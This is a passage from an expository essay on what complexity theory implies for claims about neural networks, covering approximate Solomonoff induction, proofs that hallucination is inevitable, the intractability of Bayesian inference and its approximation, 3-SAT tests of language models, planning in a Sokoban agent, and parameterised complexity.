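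The machine used by Grau-Moya and colleagues, BrainPhoque, is a variant of a minimal programming language and has seven instructions. Each random program ran for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. The researchers trained transformers and four kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a memory of what they have read. Two of the recurrent designs had an extra stack or tape for storage, and another was the LSTM, a widely used design with a more durable memory. Each network came in three sizes, and the largest transformer had six layers.

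They also trained networks on two simpler kinds of data. The first came from random sources in which up to 24 recent bits determine the probability of the next bit. An efficient algorithm called Context Tree Weighting computes the ideal Bayesian prediction for these sources exactly. The second came from 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers.

On the random sources, the largest transformer matched the ideal algorithm and the largest LSTM came close. This result is the most convincing because the ideal algorithm was available for comparison. On the algorithmic tasks, the largest transformer did best.

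Nobody could compute the ideal predictor for BrainPhoque programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated an upper bound on its loss. They took the program behind each sequence, deleted its redundant instructions, and counted log₂ 7 bits for each one that remained, or about 56 bits for 20 instructions. The ideal predictor's loss cannot exceed this total, because its mixture includes that program. It may be far lower, since many other programs, some of them shorter, can print the same output. All the networks had losses below the bound, which shows that they learned a good deal about the sequences but not how close they came to the ideal.

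The data also had little variety. Only about one in 5,000 of the randomly sampled programs produced anything but a regular pattern, so a network could get a good average score almost entirely by predicting simple repetition. Grau-Moya and colleagues built a better sampler that raised the share of interesting sequences to 2.5%, but they had not retrained their networks on its output.

The networks were trained on 256 symbols at a time. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers got worse rapidly after the 256th symbol and often made errors ten times as large as the other networks'. Young and Witbrock suspect that the transformers' position encoding was the cause, because position numbers above 256 never occurred in training. A different encoding might help, but any claim about these particular networks has to be limited to sequences of at most 256 symbols.

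### Close to the ideal on average

A network might come very close to the ideal mixture without matching it. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how much of Solomonoff's guarantee such a network would keep. They measure closeness by η, the average number of extra bits of prediction loss the network incurs over a whole sequence compared with the mixture.

If sources appear with the probabilities the mixture assigns them, the average extra squared error is at most η × ln 2, so predictions are good on average when η is small. The guarantee for any one source is much weaker, because the total error can reach the order of K + η × 2^K, where K is again the length of the source's shortest program. Li and Teng prove that the exponential term is unavoidable for infinitely many sources.

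Suppose the mixture gives an opening string a probability of one in a billion. A network could copy the mixture everywhere except after this opening, where it guesses fifty-fifty for the next 100,000 bits. Its average extra loss is at most 100,000 × 10^−9 = 0.0001 bits, which no benchmark would detect. But if a source always begins with this opening and its later bits are perfectly predictable, the network makes 100,000 useless predictions.

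Li and Teng also show that developers can limit the error on a rare kind of source by devoting a share λ of the training data to it. The average extra error on that kind is then of the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare it was originally. The paper is a preprint, and Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, which they say they checked and revised.

Two problems prevent us from applying these bounds directly to a language model. First, nobody can measure η for the full mixture, because that requires knowing the ideal predictor's loss. Second, no network has a finite η over sequences of unlimited length. A finite η would cap the network's total error on every computable sequence, but for any network, some program generates a sequence on which that error grows without limit. The bounds can therefore apply to a real network only at a fixed sequence length, and Li and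 Teng leave longer test sequences as an open problem.

No network, therefore, performs Solomonoff induction. A researcher can defend a narrower claim about a given network: on sequences of up to 256 symbols, printed by random BrainPhoque programs within 1,000 steps, it predicts on average about as well as the Bayesian mixture over those programs. She has to name the machine because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. The bound for BrainPhoque is too loose to confirm even this claim, but the corresponding claim about the simpler random sources has direct support. Both claims concern only which function the network computes. Matching predictions do not show that it keeps a weight for each program, and computing an exact mixture can be intractable even when the mixture is finite.

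### What Turing-completeness does not imply

A system is Turing-complete if it can simulate any program, given unlimited time and memory. Siegelmann and Sontag proved in 1992 that recurrent networks can be Turing-complete, and later researchers constructed Turing-complete transformers. People sometimes conclude that such a model has no computational limits.

To check whether a program P halts, a Turing-complete model can write out P's run step by step and answer yes when P stops. If P never stops, the model keeps writing, and the transcript may never contain a sign that it should answer no. Unlimited written steps let the model run any program, but the proof that the halting problem is undecidable still applies to it, because the model is itself a program. There are more exact answers about how much a limited number of written steps adds.

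Young and Witbrock point out that the constructions also rely on unlimited memory or on numbers with unlimited precision. Real models have neither. A machine with fixed memory cannot be Turing-complete, and its halting problem is computable, because a machine that returns to exactly the same state is in a loop. But BrainPhoque's 200 cells can hold about 10^246 different combinations of values, so waiting for a repeat is impractical. Finally, the constructions prove that suitable weights exist but don't show whether training finds them.

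### The diagonal argument about hallucination

Hallucination usually means a plausible but false output from a language model. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no language model can avoid it, using a construction much like CONTRARY. They assume a function f that gives the one correct output for every possible input. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one input wrong. Their argument has four steps:

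1. List all the models of some kind, at every stage of their training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. A program can produce such a list for a class that includes all current language models.
2. List all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
3. For each i, let f(sᵢ) be any answer other than the one that hᵢ gives to sᵢ.
4. Then h₀ is wrong about s₀, h₁ is wrong about s₁, and every model on the list is wrong about something.

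If f(sᵢ) instead differs from the answers of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ, then each model hₖ is wrong about every question from sₖ onwards, and so makes infinitely many errors.

The proof is valid, but it defines the correct answers after the models have answered. If s₇ is "What is the capital of France?" and h₇ answers "Paris", then f counts "Paris" as an error. By the same reasoning, a calculator that adds perfectly hallucinates with respect to the function a + b + 1. Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable in the real world because their formal world is part of it. They told Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* that every language model has "a part of the real world that it cannot learn". Their diagonal proof constructs a function that the model fails to compute, but it doesn't show that this function gives the correct answers to anyone's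 questions about the world.

Their argument is stronger when f is fixed in advance. Their list of problems includes deciding whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another, which is undecidable, and NP-complete problems, which no polynomial-time model can solve in general unless P = NP. It also includes writing out all 2^n strings of n characters from a two-letter alphabet, which cannot be done in polynomial time because the answer is too long. Any model of the relevant kind must fail on some instances of these problems, but this does not establish how often it will fail on the instances a user gives it.

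Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, make this objection precise. They prove a slightly stronger version of the inevitability theorem, then show that it is compatible with an error rate arbitrarily close to zero. Even an infinite set of questions can have a small total probability. For example, if question i comes up with probability 1/2^i, the questions after the twentieth have a combined probability of about one in a million.

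The proof by Suzuki and colleagues uses a program that memorises question-and-answer pairs and returns an empty string for anything else. Given enough correct examples from the same distribution as the later questions, the program will have seen nearly every question people ask. For questions of up to 20 characters in a 27-character alphabet, their formula requires more than 10^30 examples, far too many to collect. Suzuki and colleagues do not propose the program for use, and their theorem is not evidence that real models will become reliable. It does establish that the diagonal argument cannot explain the error rates of existing models. Explaining those rates requires a statistical argument. Xu and colleagues cite one by Kalai and Vempala, who derived a minimum hallucination rate for models whose probabilities match the actual frequencies.

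Xu and colleagues hold that their theorem does not apply to a model that can consult a database or other tools. Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, extend the inevitability argument to models that choose their outputs at random, and also propose retrieval as one of two ways around it. Retrieval can prevent factual errors, but a model and a fixed database together still form one program. They therefore cannot decide halting, and one can define an f that they fail to compute.

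A model can also decline to answer. Under the formal definition, "I don't know" is an error whenever f requires something else. Xu and colleagues concede in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but add that a model that answers some unseen questions will hallucinate in some formal world. That world need not be the actual one. For halting, where the truth is fixed, a program can avoid false statements by running P for a million steps, answering "halts" if P stops, and otherwise answering "I don't know". Since halting is undecidable, this program and every improved version that also makes no false statements must answer "I don't know" for infinitely many programs.

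## Intractable capacities and the appeal to approximation

Bayesian inference is the standard mathematical account of learning from evidence, and researchers have attributed it to both people and language models. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, and rescales the results to sum to one. Solomonoff's predictor applies this rule with every program as a hypothesis, which makes it uncomputable. The rule is computable for a finite list of hypotheses, but the list can be enormous. A doctor whose patient may have any combination of 50 diseases faces 2^50 hypotheses, or about 10^15.

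### A formula inside a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network compactly describes the probabilities of many combinations of variable values. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes, called its parents. In the textbook example in Mausam's *Bayesian Networks Inference Chapter 14*, a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm prompts a neighbour to phone. Inference means calculating the probability of some variables given the observed values of others, such as the probability of a burglary given the phone call.

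Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. As Huggins explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2013), the reason is that a network can encode a logical formula, so anyone who can do inference can also decide whether the formula is satisfiable. Take this formula with three variables:

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c) and (not a or b or not c)

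The translation has three steps:

1. Give each variable a node with no parents, which is true with probability 1/2.
2. Give each clause, meaning each bracket, a node whose parents are its three variables. Its table makes it true with probability 1 if the clause holds and with probability 0 if it doesn't.
3. Add a final node that is true exactly when all the clause nodes are true.

The variables a, b and c have eight possible truth assignments, each with probability 1/8. The first clause excludes the assignment in which all three are false, the second excludes a and b true with c false, and the third excludes a and c true with b false. Five assignments remain, so the final node is true with probability 5/8. If the formula also contained the other five possible clauses, no assignment would satisfy it and the probability would be 0. In general, the probability is the number of satisfying assignments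 divided by 2^n, where n is the number of variables, so it is above zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

The translation must also be efficient. If a formula has 200 clauses, a final node with all of them as parents would need a table of 2^200 rows. Combining the clauses two at a time through intermediate nodes avoids this. A formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses becomes a network of 449 nodes, each with at most eight rows in its table. A fast algorithm for exact inference would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. *Parameterized Complexity Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022) contains a similar translation for cliques, in which a node has a probability above zero exactly when a friendship network contains a clique of a given size.

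Exact inference is probably harder than NP, because the final node's probability shows how many assignments satisfy the formula as well as whether any do. Such counting problems form the class #P. Huggins notes that a fast way to count would also give a fast way to solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy.

### Learning from a prompt as Bayesian inference

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Given "Paris: France, Rome: Italy, Tokyo:", a model continues with "Japan". Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that this is implicit Bayesian inference. On their account, each training document reflects a hidden concept, the model learns to infer that concept from the text so far, and it uses the examples in a prompt to identify which concept applies.

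Wurgaft and colleagues made the idea more precise in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). They trained transformers on mixtures of simple tasks and compared the outputs with those of two Bayesian predictors. One predictor's prior covers only the tasks that occurred in training, and the other's covers the whole distribution from which those tasks came. A weighted average of the two predictors' outputs closely matched the transformers' outputs throughout training.

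Evidence from larger models supports the other side. When the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian predictor's forecast should not change on average as it conditions on samples from its own predictions. Falck, Wang and Holmes tested several language models for this property in 2024, found violations, and concluded that the models' in-context learning is not Bayesian.

Cooper's theorem does not settle this dispute, because "performs Bayesian inference" refers to a different function for each family of hypotheses, and some of these functions are easy to compute. Martin, Frazier and Robert (2022) describe the original case, in which the probability θ of success is unknown and all its values are equally likely beforehand. After x successes in n trials, the probability density of θ is proportional to θ^x (1 − θ)^(n − x). The probability that the next trial succeeds is then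 (x + 1)/(n + 2), which a model can compute from the two counts x and n alone. For example, seven heads in ten tosses give 8/12, or about 67%.

| Family of hypotheses | Work for an exact answer |
|---|---|
| Coin with unknown bias | Two counts and a division |
| List of k possible tasks, n examples | About k × n multiplications |
| Hidden process with s states | About s² multiplications per token |
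| Discrete network with at most one path between any two nodes | Proportional to the size of the network |
| Arbitrary discrete network | More than polynomial in the worst case, unless P = NP |

Polytrees are networks with at most one path between any two nodes. Inference in a polytree is easy when all the variables are discrete, but according to *Inference in Hybrid Networks* (2013), it can be NP-hard when some are continuous.

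Wurgaft and colleagues experimented on simple families, for which an exact Bayesian answer is available for comparison. Their results support attributing Bayesian inference to a model on those families. The claim that a language model performs Bayesian inference over whatever its prompt describes is much broader, since a prompt can describe the 449-node network above.

### What an approximation has to be close to

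The usual reply is that the system only approximates Bayesian inference, and cognitive scientists who model people as Bayesians have given it for decades. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij object in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximating an intractable inference is often intractable too. Their example is the search for the most probable explanation, which takes a network and a set of observations and returns the most probable assignment of true and false to the hypotheses. This is NP-hard. Finding an assignment whose probability is close to the maximum is also NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is at least q, for any fixed q between 0 and 1.

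Kwisthout and van Rooij, in *Bridging the Gap between Theory and Practice of Approximate Bayesian Inference*, distinguish three kinds of approximate answer: those close in value to the best answer, those similar to it in structure, and those that are probably correct. Suppose a car won't start, and the evidence gives a probability of 40% to a dead battery alone, 38% to a faulty alternator together with a blown fuse, and 2% to a dead battery with a blown fuse. A mechanic who reports the alternator and the fuse has an answer close in value to the best one, though it is wrong about all three parts. If he reports the battery and the fuse, his answer is similar in structure to the best one, since it is wrong only about the fuse, but its probability is only 2%. A procedure that returns "battery alone" on nine runs out of ten is probably correct, however wrong its answer is on the tenth.

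Dagum and Luby showed in 1993 that approximating the value of a probability is also NP-hard. If p is the true probability, a relative approximation with error ε is a number between p/(1 + ε) and p(1 + ε). Such a number is zero exactly when p is zero, so a relative approximation of the final node's probability determines whether the formula is satisfiable, however large ε is.

An absolute approximation only has to lie within ε of p. This is easy for the final node alone, since checking 10,000 random assignments usually gives its probability to within 0.01. Such an estimate can't distinguish zero from 2^−50, but an observation can magnify the difference. Suppose we add a bell and a hidden switch that is on or off with equal probability. When the switch is on, the bell rings if the formula's final node is true. When the switch is off, the bell rings only if 2n fair coins all land heads. The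 problem is to infer whether the switch is on, given that the bell rang.

For the formula above, the bell rings with probability 5/8 when the switch is on and 1/64 when it is off, so given that it rings, the switch is on with probability 40/41, or about 98%. If the formula were unsatisfiable, this probability would be 0. For larger satisfiable formulas it is even closer to 1, because one satisfying assignment among 2^n is far likelier than 2n heads in a row. An estimate that is off by 0.4 would still fall on the correct side of one half. The textbook page *Probabilistic Inference* (artint.info) states that, in general, estimating a probability to within any absolute error below 0.5 is NP-hard. Simulating the network doesn't help, because only runs in which the bell rings are informative, and with 50 variables and a single satisfying assignment, it rings about once in 2^51 runs.

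In many cases, finding an answer similar in structure to the best one is no easier than finding the best one. Suppose a fast procedure assigned true or false to 100 hypotheses and always came within three mistakes of the best assignment. Only 166,751 assignments differ from its answer in at most three places, so a second program could check each one and keep the best. Together, the two programs would find the exact optimum in polynomial time. In their 2012 paper on heuristics, van Rooij and colleagues prove that this holds for any fixed number of mistakes, provided that a program can quickly recognise the best answer among the candidates.

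A similar argument applies to a procedure that is probably correct on every input. If an efficient randomised program answered every satisfiability question correctly with probability 51%, another program could run it 50,000 times with fresh random choices and take the majority answer, which would be wrong less than once in 20,000 questions. Efficient randomised algorithms could then solve every problem in NP, which few theorists believe. The argument requires a fixed margin over chance on every formula, so it doesn't rule out a program that is right about most of the formulas people ask about and always wrong about the rest.

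Some intractable problems do have good approximations. Kwisthout and van Rooij contrast the knapsack problem, which an algorithm can approximate to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, with the search for the largest clique, which is about as hard to approximate as a problem can be. The difficulty of approximating cliques carries over to choosing pizza toppings with bonuses and penalties for pairs. In the translation from cliques to toppings, dropping one topping from each clashing pair in a set of value v always leaves a clique of at least v people. A polynomial-time algorithm that guaranteed even 1% of the best pizza's value would therefore guarantee a clique at least 1% as large as the largest, which is impossible unless P = NP. So the researcher who credited her model with choosing the best combination can't defend her claim by changing "best" to "nearly best" for all menus.

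### When approximation does help

The hardness proof for Bayesian networks uses probability tables full of zeros and ones. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, traced the difficulty to such extreme probabilities and gave a randomised algorithm that computes relative approximations in polynomial time when no variable depends too sharply on its parents. Huggins describes this condition as a limit on the ratio between the highest and lowest probability a variable's value can have as the variable's parents vary. He concludes that near-determinism makes inference hard and that inference is tractable when the variables are really random.

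His conclusion also requires that the number of observations be small. Suppose each clause of a formula has a set of unreliable detectors, each of which goes off with probability 0.9 if the clause holds and 0.1 if it fails. No probability table contains an extreme value. But if there are as many detectors per clause as there are variables, and all of them have gone off, nearly all the probability falls on assignments that satisfy the formula, if any exist. A fast approximate reasoner could then find a satisfying assignment by setting the variables one at a time to their more likely values. Noise makes inference feasible for a reasoner with a handful of observations, but a long prompt can contain thousands.

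Kwisthout and van Rooij argue that a researcher who claims that approximation makes an inference tractable must say which kind of approximation she means. If that kind is still NP-hard, she must also identify properties of the input, prove that the approximation is tractable when their values are small, and give evidence that they are small in the cases where the system performs well.

A reasoner may want the explanation that is best in most possible worlds, where a world is one setting of the unobserved variables. A sampling procedure picks some worlds at random, finds the best explanation in each, and returns the most common one. If 90% of worlds have the same best explanation, a sample of 15 gives the wrong answer less than once in 20,000 times. If only 50.1% do, the procedure needs about a million samples to be right 98% of the time, and the number needed grows exponentially as the winning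 margin shrinks towards a single world. Sampling is fast only if a large majority of worlds share the same best explanation and each world is easy to solve. Limiting how tangled the network's connections are (its treewidth) and how many values each variable can take meets the second condition.

Approximate inference probably works well only under some such restriction. Kwisthout and colleagues argue that modellers report good results because they run their algorithms on inputs for which the computation is tractable, even though their theories cover all inputs.

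### Heuristics and the function they compute

A heuristic is a procedure that often gives the right answer but isn't guaranteed to. For the pizza menus, a natural heuristic is to keep adding whichever topping raises the value most and to stop when no topping raises it. Suppose ham is worth 3 and olives and capers are worth 2 each. Having olives and capers together adds another 3, while combining ham with each of them subtracts 4. The heuristic picks ham and stops at a value of 3, but the best pizza has olives and capers and is worth 7.

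Van Rooij and colleagues use this kind of mismatch to argue that a heuristic can't explain how a system computes F. If a researcher says that a model computes the best combination by adding toppings greedily, the two parts of her claim predict different recommendations for this menu. If the model recommends olives and capers, she is wrong about the algorithm, and if it recommends ham, she is wrong about the function. The heuristic computes a different function, F_H, which she could define as the set of toppings that greedy addition reaches.

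Unless P = NP, a model with a fixed set of fast heuristics cannot find the best pizza for every menu, even if it uses whichever heuristic suits the menu. If at least one of them gave the right answer for each menu, a program could run them all, compare the values of the results and keep the highest, which would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. For problems in which comparing answers is itself hard, at least one heuristic might give the right answer in each case, but no fast procedure could pick it out.

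Van Rooij and colleagues recommend revising F and give two precedents. The philosopher Cherniak replaced the ideal of drawing all sound inferences from one's beliefs with a requirement to draw some of them, and the psychologist Gigerenzer replaced the best decision with one that is good enough. A researcher still has to prove that these changes make the task easy, even though they sound as if they do.

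Satisfiability shows that intuition can mislead us about which approximations are tractable. If every clause contains three different variables, a random assignment satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average, and a simple algorithm always finds an assignment that does at least as well. Håstad proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any higher fraction unless P = NP, even for formulas that can be fully satisfied. Raising the required guarantee from 87% to 88% therefore makes an easy problem intractable. Yet if each clause has only two variables, an algorithm can quickly find an assignment that satisfies every clause whenever one exists.

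A defender of F can answer that F_H alone is not enough, because the definition of greedy addition doesn't specify what the procedure is for or imply that recommending ham was a mistake. F does both, and it may also predict the model's answers on ordinary menus better than any F_H that researchers can yet write down. Scientists often use such idealisations. For example, a pocket calculator is said to compute square roots even though it returns the square root of 2 to only a dozen digits.

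Van Rooij and colleagues accept an idealised function if the system can tractably approximate it. The calculator qualifies because its error is below a known bound for every input, but no polynomial-time procedure has such a bound for the pizzas. In later work they also allow an intractable F as a working hypothesis, so long as researchers eventually replace it with the function the system computes. A researcher can keep the advantages of F by presenting it as the goal that explains why the heuristic is useful, separately from her claim about what the model computes.

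Resource rationality offers a principled way to choose the replacement. Lieder and Griffiths, who developed it in psychology, ask which program a system should run given its hardware and the problems it meets. The answer is the program with the highest expected value of

quality of the result − cost of the time and computation used,

among all programs that the hardware can run. The optimum is now over programs, and each candidate is feasible by definition, so the function it computes is tractable too. The account of in-context learning by Wurgaft and colleagues has a similar structure, since it explains which of the two predictors a transformer uses by weighing its accuracy against its complexity.

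This answers the intractability objection to F but gives up the original claim. Even the best feasible program for an NP-hard inference may be far from Bayesian on many inputs. Finding that program can also be intractable, so a researcher can't assume that training or evolution has produced it. She can, however, test whether a particular feasible program predicts the model's answers, including its mistakes.

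### Behaving "as if"

Another defence is that a rational theory doesn't describe the system's computations. The psychologists Chater and Oaksford compare people to birds. Aerodynamics helps explain the shape of a bird's wing, but birds don't calculate airflow, so the difficulty of the calculations doesn't stop them from flying. People might likewise use successful algorithms that make them behave as if they had calculated the optimal response, without actually calculating it. If so, Chater and Oaksford conclude, worries about computational complexity disappear.

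Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, examine five things that "as if" could mean. Two are heuristics and approximation, which face the difficulties above. The others concern how the system gets its answers:

- It might get them by a physical process that isn't computation. People have claimed that soap films find the shortest network connecting a set of points, an NP-hard problem, but such claims have not held up. For a language model this option is closed anyway, because it runs on a computer.
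- It might compute them unconsciously, or by spreading activity through a network with no explicit probabilities in it. NP-hardness covers those procedures too.
- Evolution or learning might have worked out the answers beforehand. Like the table of pizza menus, this could work only for a short list of situations.

Chater and Oaksford are right that a system can match a Bayesian's answers without knowing any probability theory. But an intractability proof applies to any mechanism that produces those answers. If no fast procedure gives them on every input, then people don't behave as if they had calculated them on every input either.

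Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues accept one meaning of the claim that a system behaves as if it computed F, which is that the system computes a tractable function F′ that agrees with F on all the inputs it normally receives. Similarly, birds fly well in ordinary winds but may fail in a violent storm, so an explanation of their flight has to mention the range of winds as well as the wings. If F is NP-hard, the system's answers must differ from F on infinitely many inputs outside the normal range. To use this meaning, a researcher has to bound the normal inputs and prove that F is tractable within those bounds. If she can find no plausible bounds that work, she has to start again with another F.

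*How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science's blessing* (van Rooij, 2015) distinguishes two ways F can be wrong. F is an overgeneralisation if it correctly describes every input within the capacity's real domain but also covers inputs outside it, and a mischaracterisation if it is wrong about inputs within the domain. An intractability proof alone doesn't show which of the two applies. The hypothesis that a model does Bayesian inference may be an overgeneralisation from coins and short lists of tasks, in which case the researcher only has to shrink the domain. If the model's forecasts drift even on simple sequences, as Falck, Wang and Holmes reported, the researcher needs a different function.

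### Hard formulas and typical ones

Intractability proofs concern the worst case, so the inputs a system normally receives may all be easy. Random 3-SAT shows how sharply difficulty can vary within a single problem. To generate an instance, a program picks three of n variables at random for each of m clauses and negates each variable with probability 1/2. Any given assignment satisfies a clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2^n × (7/8)^m.

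A random 3-SAT formula with 50 variables and 150 clauses, or three clauses per variable, has about two million satisfying assignments on average, and a solver usually finds one quickly. With 300 clauses the average is below 0.005, so almost every formula is unsatisfiable. Formulas go from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable at about 4.27 clauses per variable, and the change becomes more abrupt as the number of variables grows. At that ratio, the average for 50 variables is still in the hundreds, but most of it comes from a minority of formulas with very many solutions. Mitchell, Selman and Levesque found in 1992 that formulas near the change took standard solvers by far the longest. Formulas with few clauses have many solutions to find, and those with many clauses produce contradictions early in the search. Near the change, a solver may have to search for a long time before it can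 determine whether a formula is satisfiable.

Hazra and colleagues used this pattern to test language models in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025). The models did worse on formulas from the hard region, though the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 was a partial exception. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can solve. The test design remains useful because it varies difficulty separately from length. Above the ratio of 4.27, formulas get easier as they get longer, so if a model's accuracy recovers there, length alone doesn't explain its failures in the hard region.

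A dip in accuracy near 4.27 clauses per variable doesn't show that a model searches for solutions. A program that answers "satisfiable" whenever the ratio is below 4.27 would produce the same dip. It would be almost perfect far from that ratio and no better than chance close to it, even though it never reads what the clauses contain. A test can exclude this shortcut by requiring a satisfying assignment, which a short program can check, or by comparing satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas that have the same ratio.

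The size of the formulas also matters. A formula with ten variables has only 1,024 possible assignments and, at the critical ratio, about 43 clauses. A model with a long chain of thought could check every assignment, so success on such formulas reveals little about how its method would scale, and failure isn't a consequence of NP-hardness. A formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 assignments, too many to try one by one. Good solvers still handle random formulas of that size easily, because they can discard large groups of assignments at once.

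### An agent that plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a warehouse keeper pushes boxes onto marked squares. He can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Culberson proved in the 1990s that deciding whether a level has a solution is PSPACE-complete when boards can be any size. Unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time procedure can decide this for every level.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues at DeepMind used trial and error to train a recurrent network to play Sokoban, without giving it a search procedure or a model of the game. The standard levels are ten squares by ten, including the outer wall, and contain four boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues later trained a version with 1.29 million weights. Such agents solve nearly all the ordinary test levels and a smaller share of those selected for difficulty.

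The hardness theorem does not apply to this domain. Four boxes can be arranged on the 64 inner squares in 635,376 ways, and the keeper can stand on any of the other 60 squares, so a level has at most about 38 million states. An ordinary laptop can search them all, but the network has far too little memory to do so. Its internal state consists of about 20,000 numbers, or some 600,000 bits at ordinary precision, and marking which states it had visited would take about 38 million bits. It also has only nine layer updates per move. If it plans, it must use a method that needs less memory and computation than exhaustive search.

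In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside the agent by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed a route, which often became more accurate as the agent computed for longer. When the researchers altered the activity to represent a different route, the agent tended to follow that one. This is better evidence than the probes alone, because a probe can detect information that a network never uses.

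Extra computation before the first move also helps the agent solve more levels. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it sometimes walks in circles at the start of a difficult level, which gives it more updates before it has to push a box. They later analysed the weights and described connections that extend planned paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another path can replace it.

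These findings support the claim that the agent builds a plan, revises it and acts on it on small levels like those used in training, but not that it computes a solution for every solvable level, since it fails on some even at the standard size. Taufeeque and colleagues also adapted the network to larger boards, where it solved some difficult levels unlike any in its training. The planning method is therefore useful on a wider range of levels, and measuring how the solve rate falls as boards and numbers of boxes grow would show where it stops being useful.

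## Parameterised complexity: finding the restriction that makes a capacity feasible

A Sokoban level gets harder with a larger board and with more boxes, but adding boxes makes it harder much faster. With four boxes, doubling the inner board from 64 squares to 128 multiplies the number of possible states by about 35. Doubling the boxes from four to eight on the original board multiplies it by about 6,500. Classical complexity theory describes an input by a single number, its length, so a hardness proof does not show this difference. Parameterised complexity theory adds a second number, the parameter, which measures another feature of the input, such as the number of boxes. A researcher can use it to find which feature makes a capacity hard, and then claim the capacity only for inputs where that feature is small.

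### Keeping the parameter out of the exponent

Suppose an organiser has a list of 1,000 guests, and some pairs of them refuse to be in the same room. She wants to know whether removing at most ten people would end every conflict. Computer scientists call this problem vertex cover, and it is NP-complete when the maximum number of removals, k, is part of the input.

There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten guests to strike from a list of 1,000. Trying them all is usually estimated at n^k steps, which is 10^30 here. A better algorithm picks any remaining conflict, say between Ann and Bob. One of them has to go, so the algorithm tries striking Ann and, separately, striking Bob, then repeats this on each of the two shorter lists. Each branch can strike at most ten guests, so there are at most 2^10 = 1,024 branches. If each takes about n steps, the total is 2^k × n, or about a million. A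 computer that performs a billion steps a second would take a thousandth of a second to run a million steps and 3 × 10^13 years to run 10^30.

A parameterised problem attaches a parameter k to every input. It is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) times a polynomial in the input size n, where f can be any computable function of k alone. Both formulas above are polynomial in n once k is fixed at ten. But one extra strike doubles 2^k × n and multiplies n^k by 1,000, because k is in the exponent of n.

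Now suppose the organiser wants ten guests who have no conflicts with one another. Nobody knows an FPT algorithm for this problem, and it is W[1]-hard, which means that every problem in the class W[1] reduces to it with the new parameter bounded by a function of the old one. Theorists widely believe that no W[1]-hard problem is FPT. This follows from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but it could still be true if the hypothesis is false.

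Some parameters don't help. Colouring a map is already NP-hard with three colours, so taking the number of colours as the parameter can't make the problem FPT unless P = NP.

The two questions about guests show how much the choice of parameter matters. The guests who remain after others are struck off have no conflicts with each other, so both questions concern the same groups, but the parameter is the number of guests removed in one and the number who stay in the other. Similarly, when all the toppings on a pizza menu have equal value and some pairs clash, finding the best pizza is FPT in the number of toppings left out and W[1]-hard in the number included.

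A program can also shrink the input of an FPT problem. Any guest with more than ten conflicts must be struck off, since keeping them would mean striking off more than ten others. Once those guests are off the list, ten strikes can remove at most 100 conflicts. If more than 100 remain, the answer is no. Otherwise, at most 200 people are still involved in a conflict, however long the original list was. Besold and Robere (2013), in *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the problems with such a shrinking procedure are exactly the FPT problems. They suggest that the procedure resembles the way people often solve a complicated problem by first reducing it to a simpler one with the same solution, but they report no experiment on this.

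### From a hardness proof to a prediction

Cognitive scientists have turned these ideas into a method for repairing a theory that credits people with an intractable function. It works equally well for a claim about a trained model:

1. State the capacity as a function F.
2. Prove that F is NP-hard or worse.
3. List features of the input that might be responsible, and define each as a number.
4. Find out for which sets of these parameters F is FPT, and for which it is W[1]-hard or NP-hard even at fixed values. Adding a parameter to a set that works never spoils it, so the smallest sets are the informative ones.
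5. Restate the capacity as computing F on inputs where the parameters in one such set are small, and specify how small.
6. Check that they really are small in the inputs for which people claim the capacity.
7. Predict that performance falls as these parameters grow, even if the input stays the same length.

The parameter that makes a problem feasible may have little to do with input size. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018), in *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, give the example of the travelling salesman problem. If all the places lie on a circle, the shortest tour goes round it. More generally, the problem is FPT in the number of places inside the outer boundary of the map. An algorithm that uses this parameter can need far less work for 1,000 places with five inside the boundary than for 50 places with 40 inside it.

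Step 6 prevents the researcher from choosing a restriction, such as the additive pizza menu, just because it makes the mathematics easy.

### Bayesian inference and treewidth

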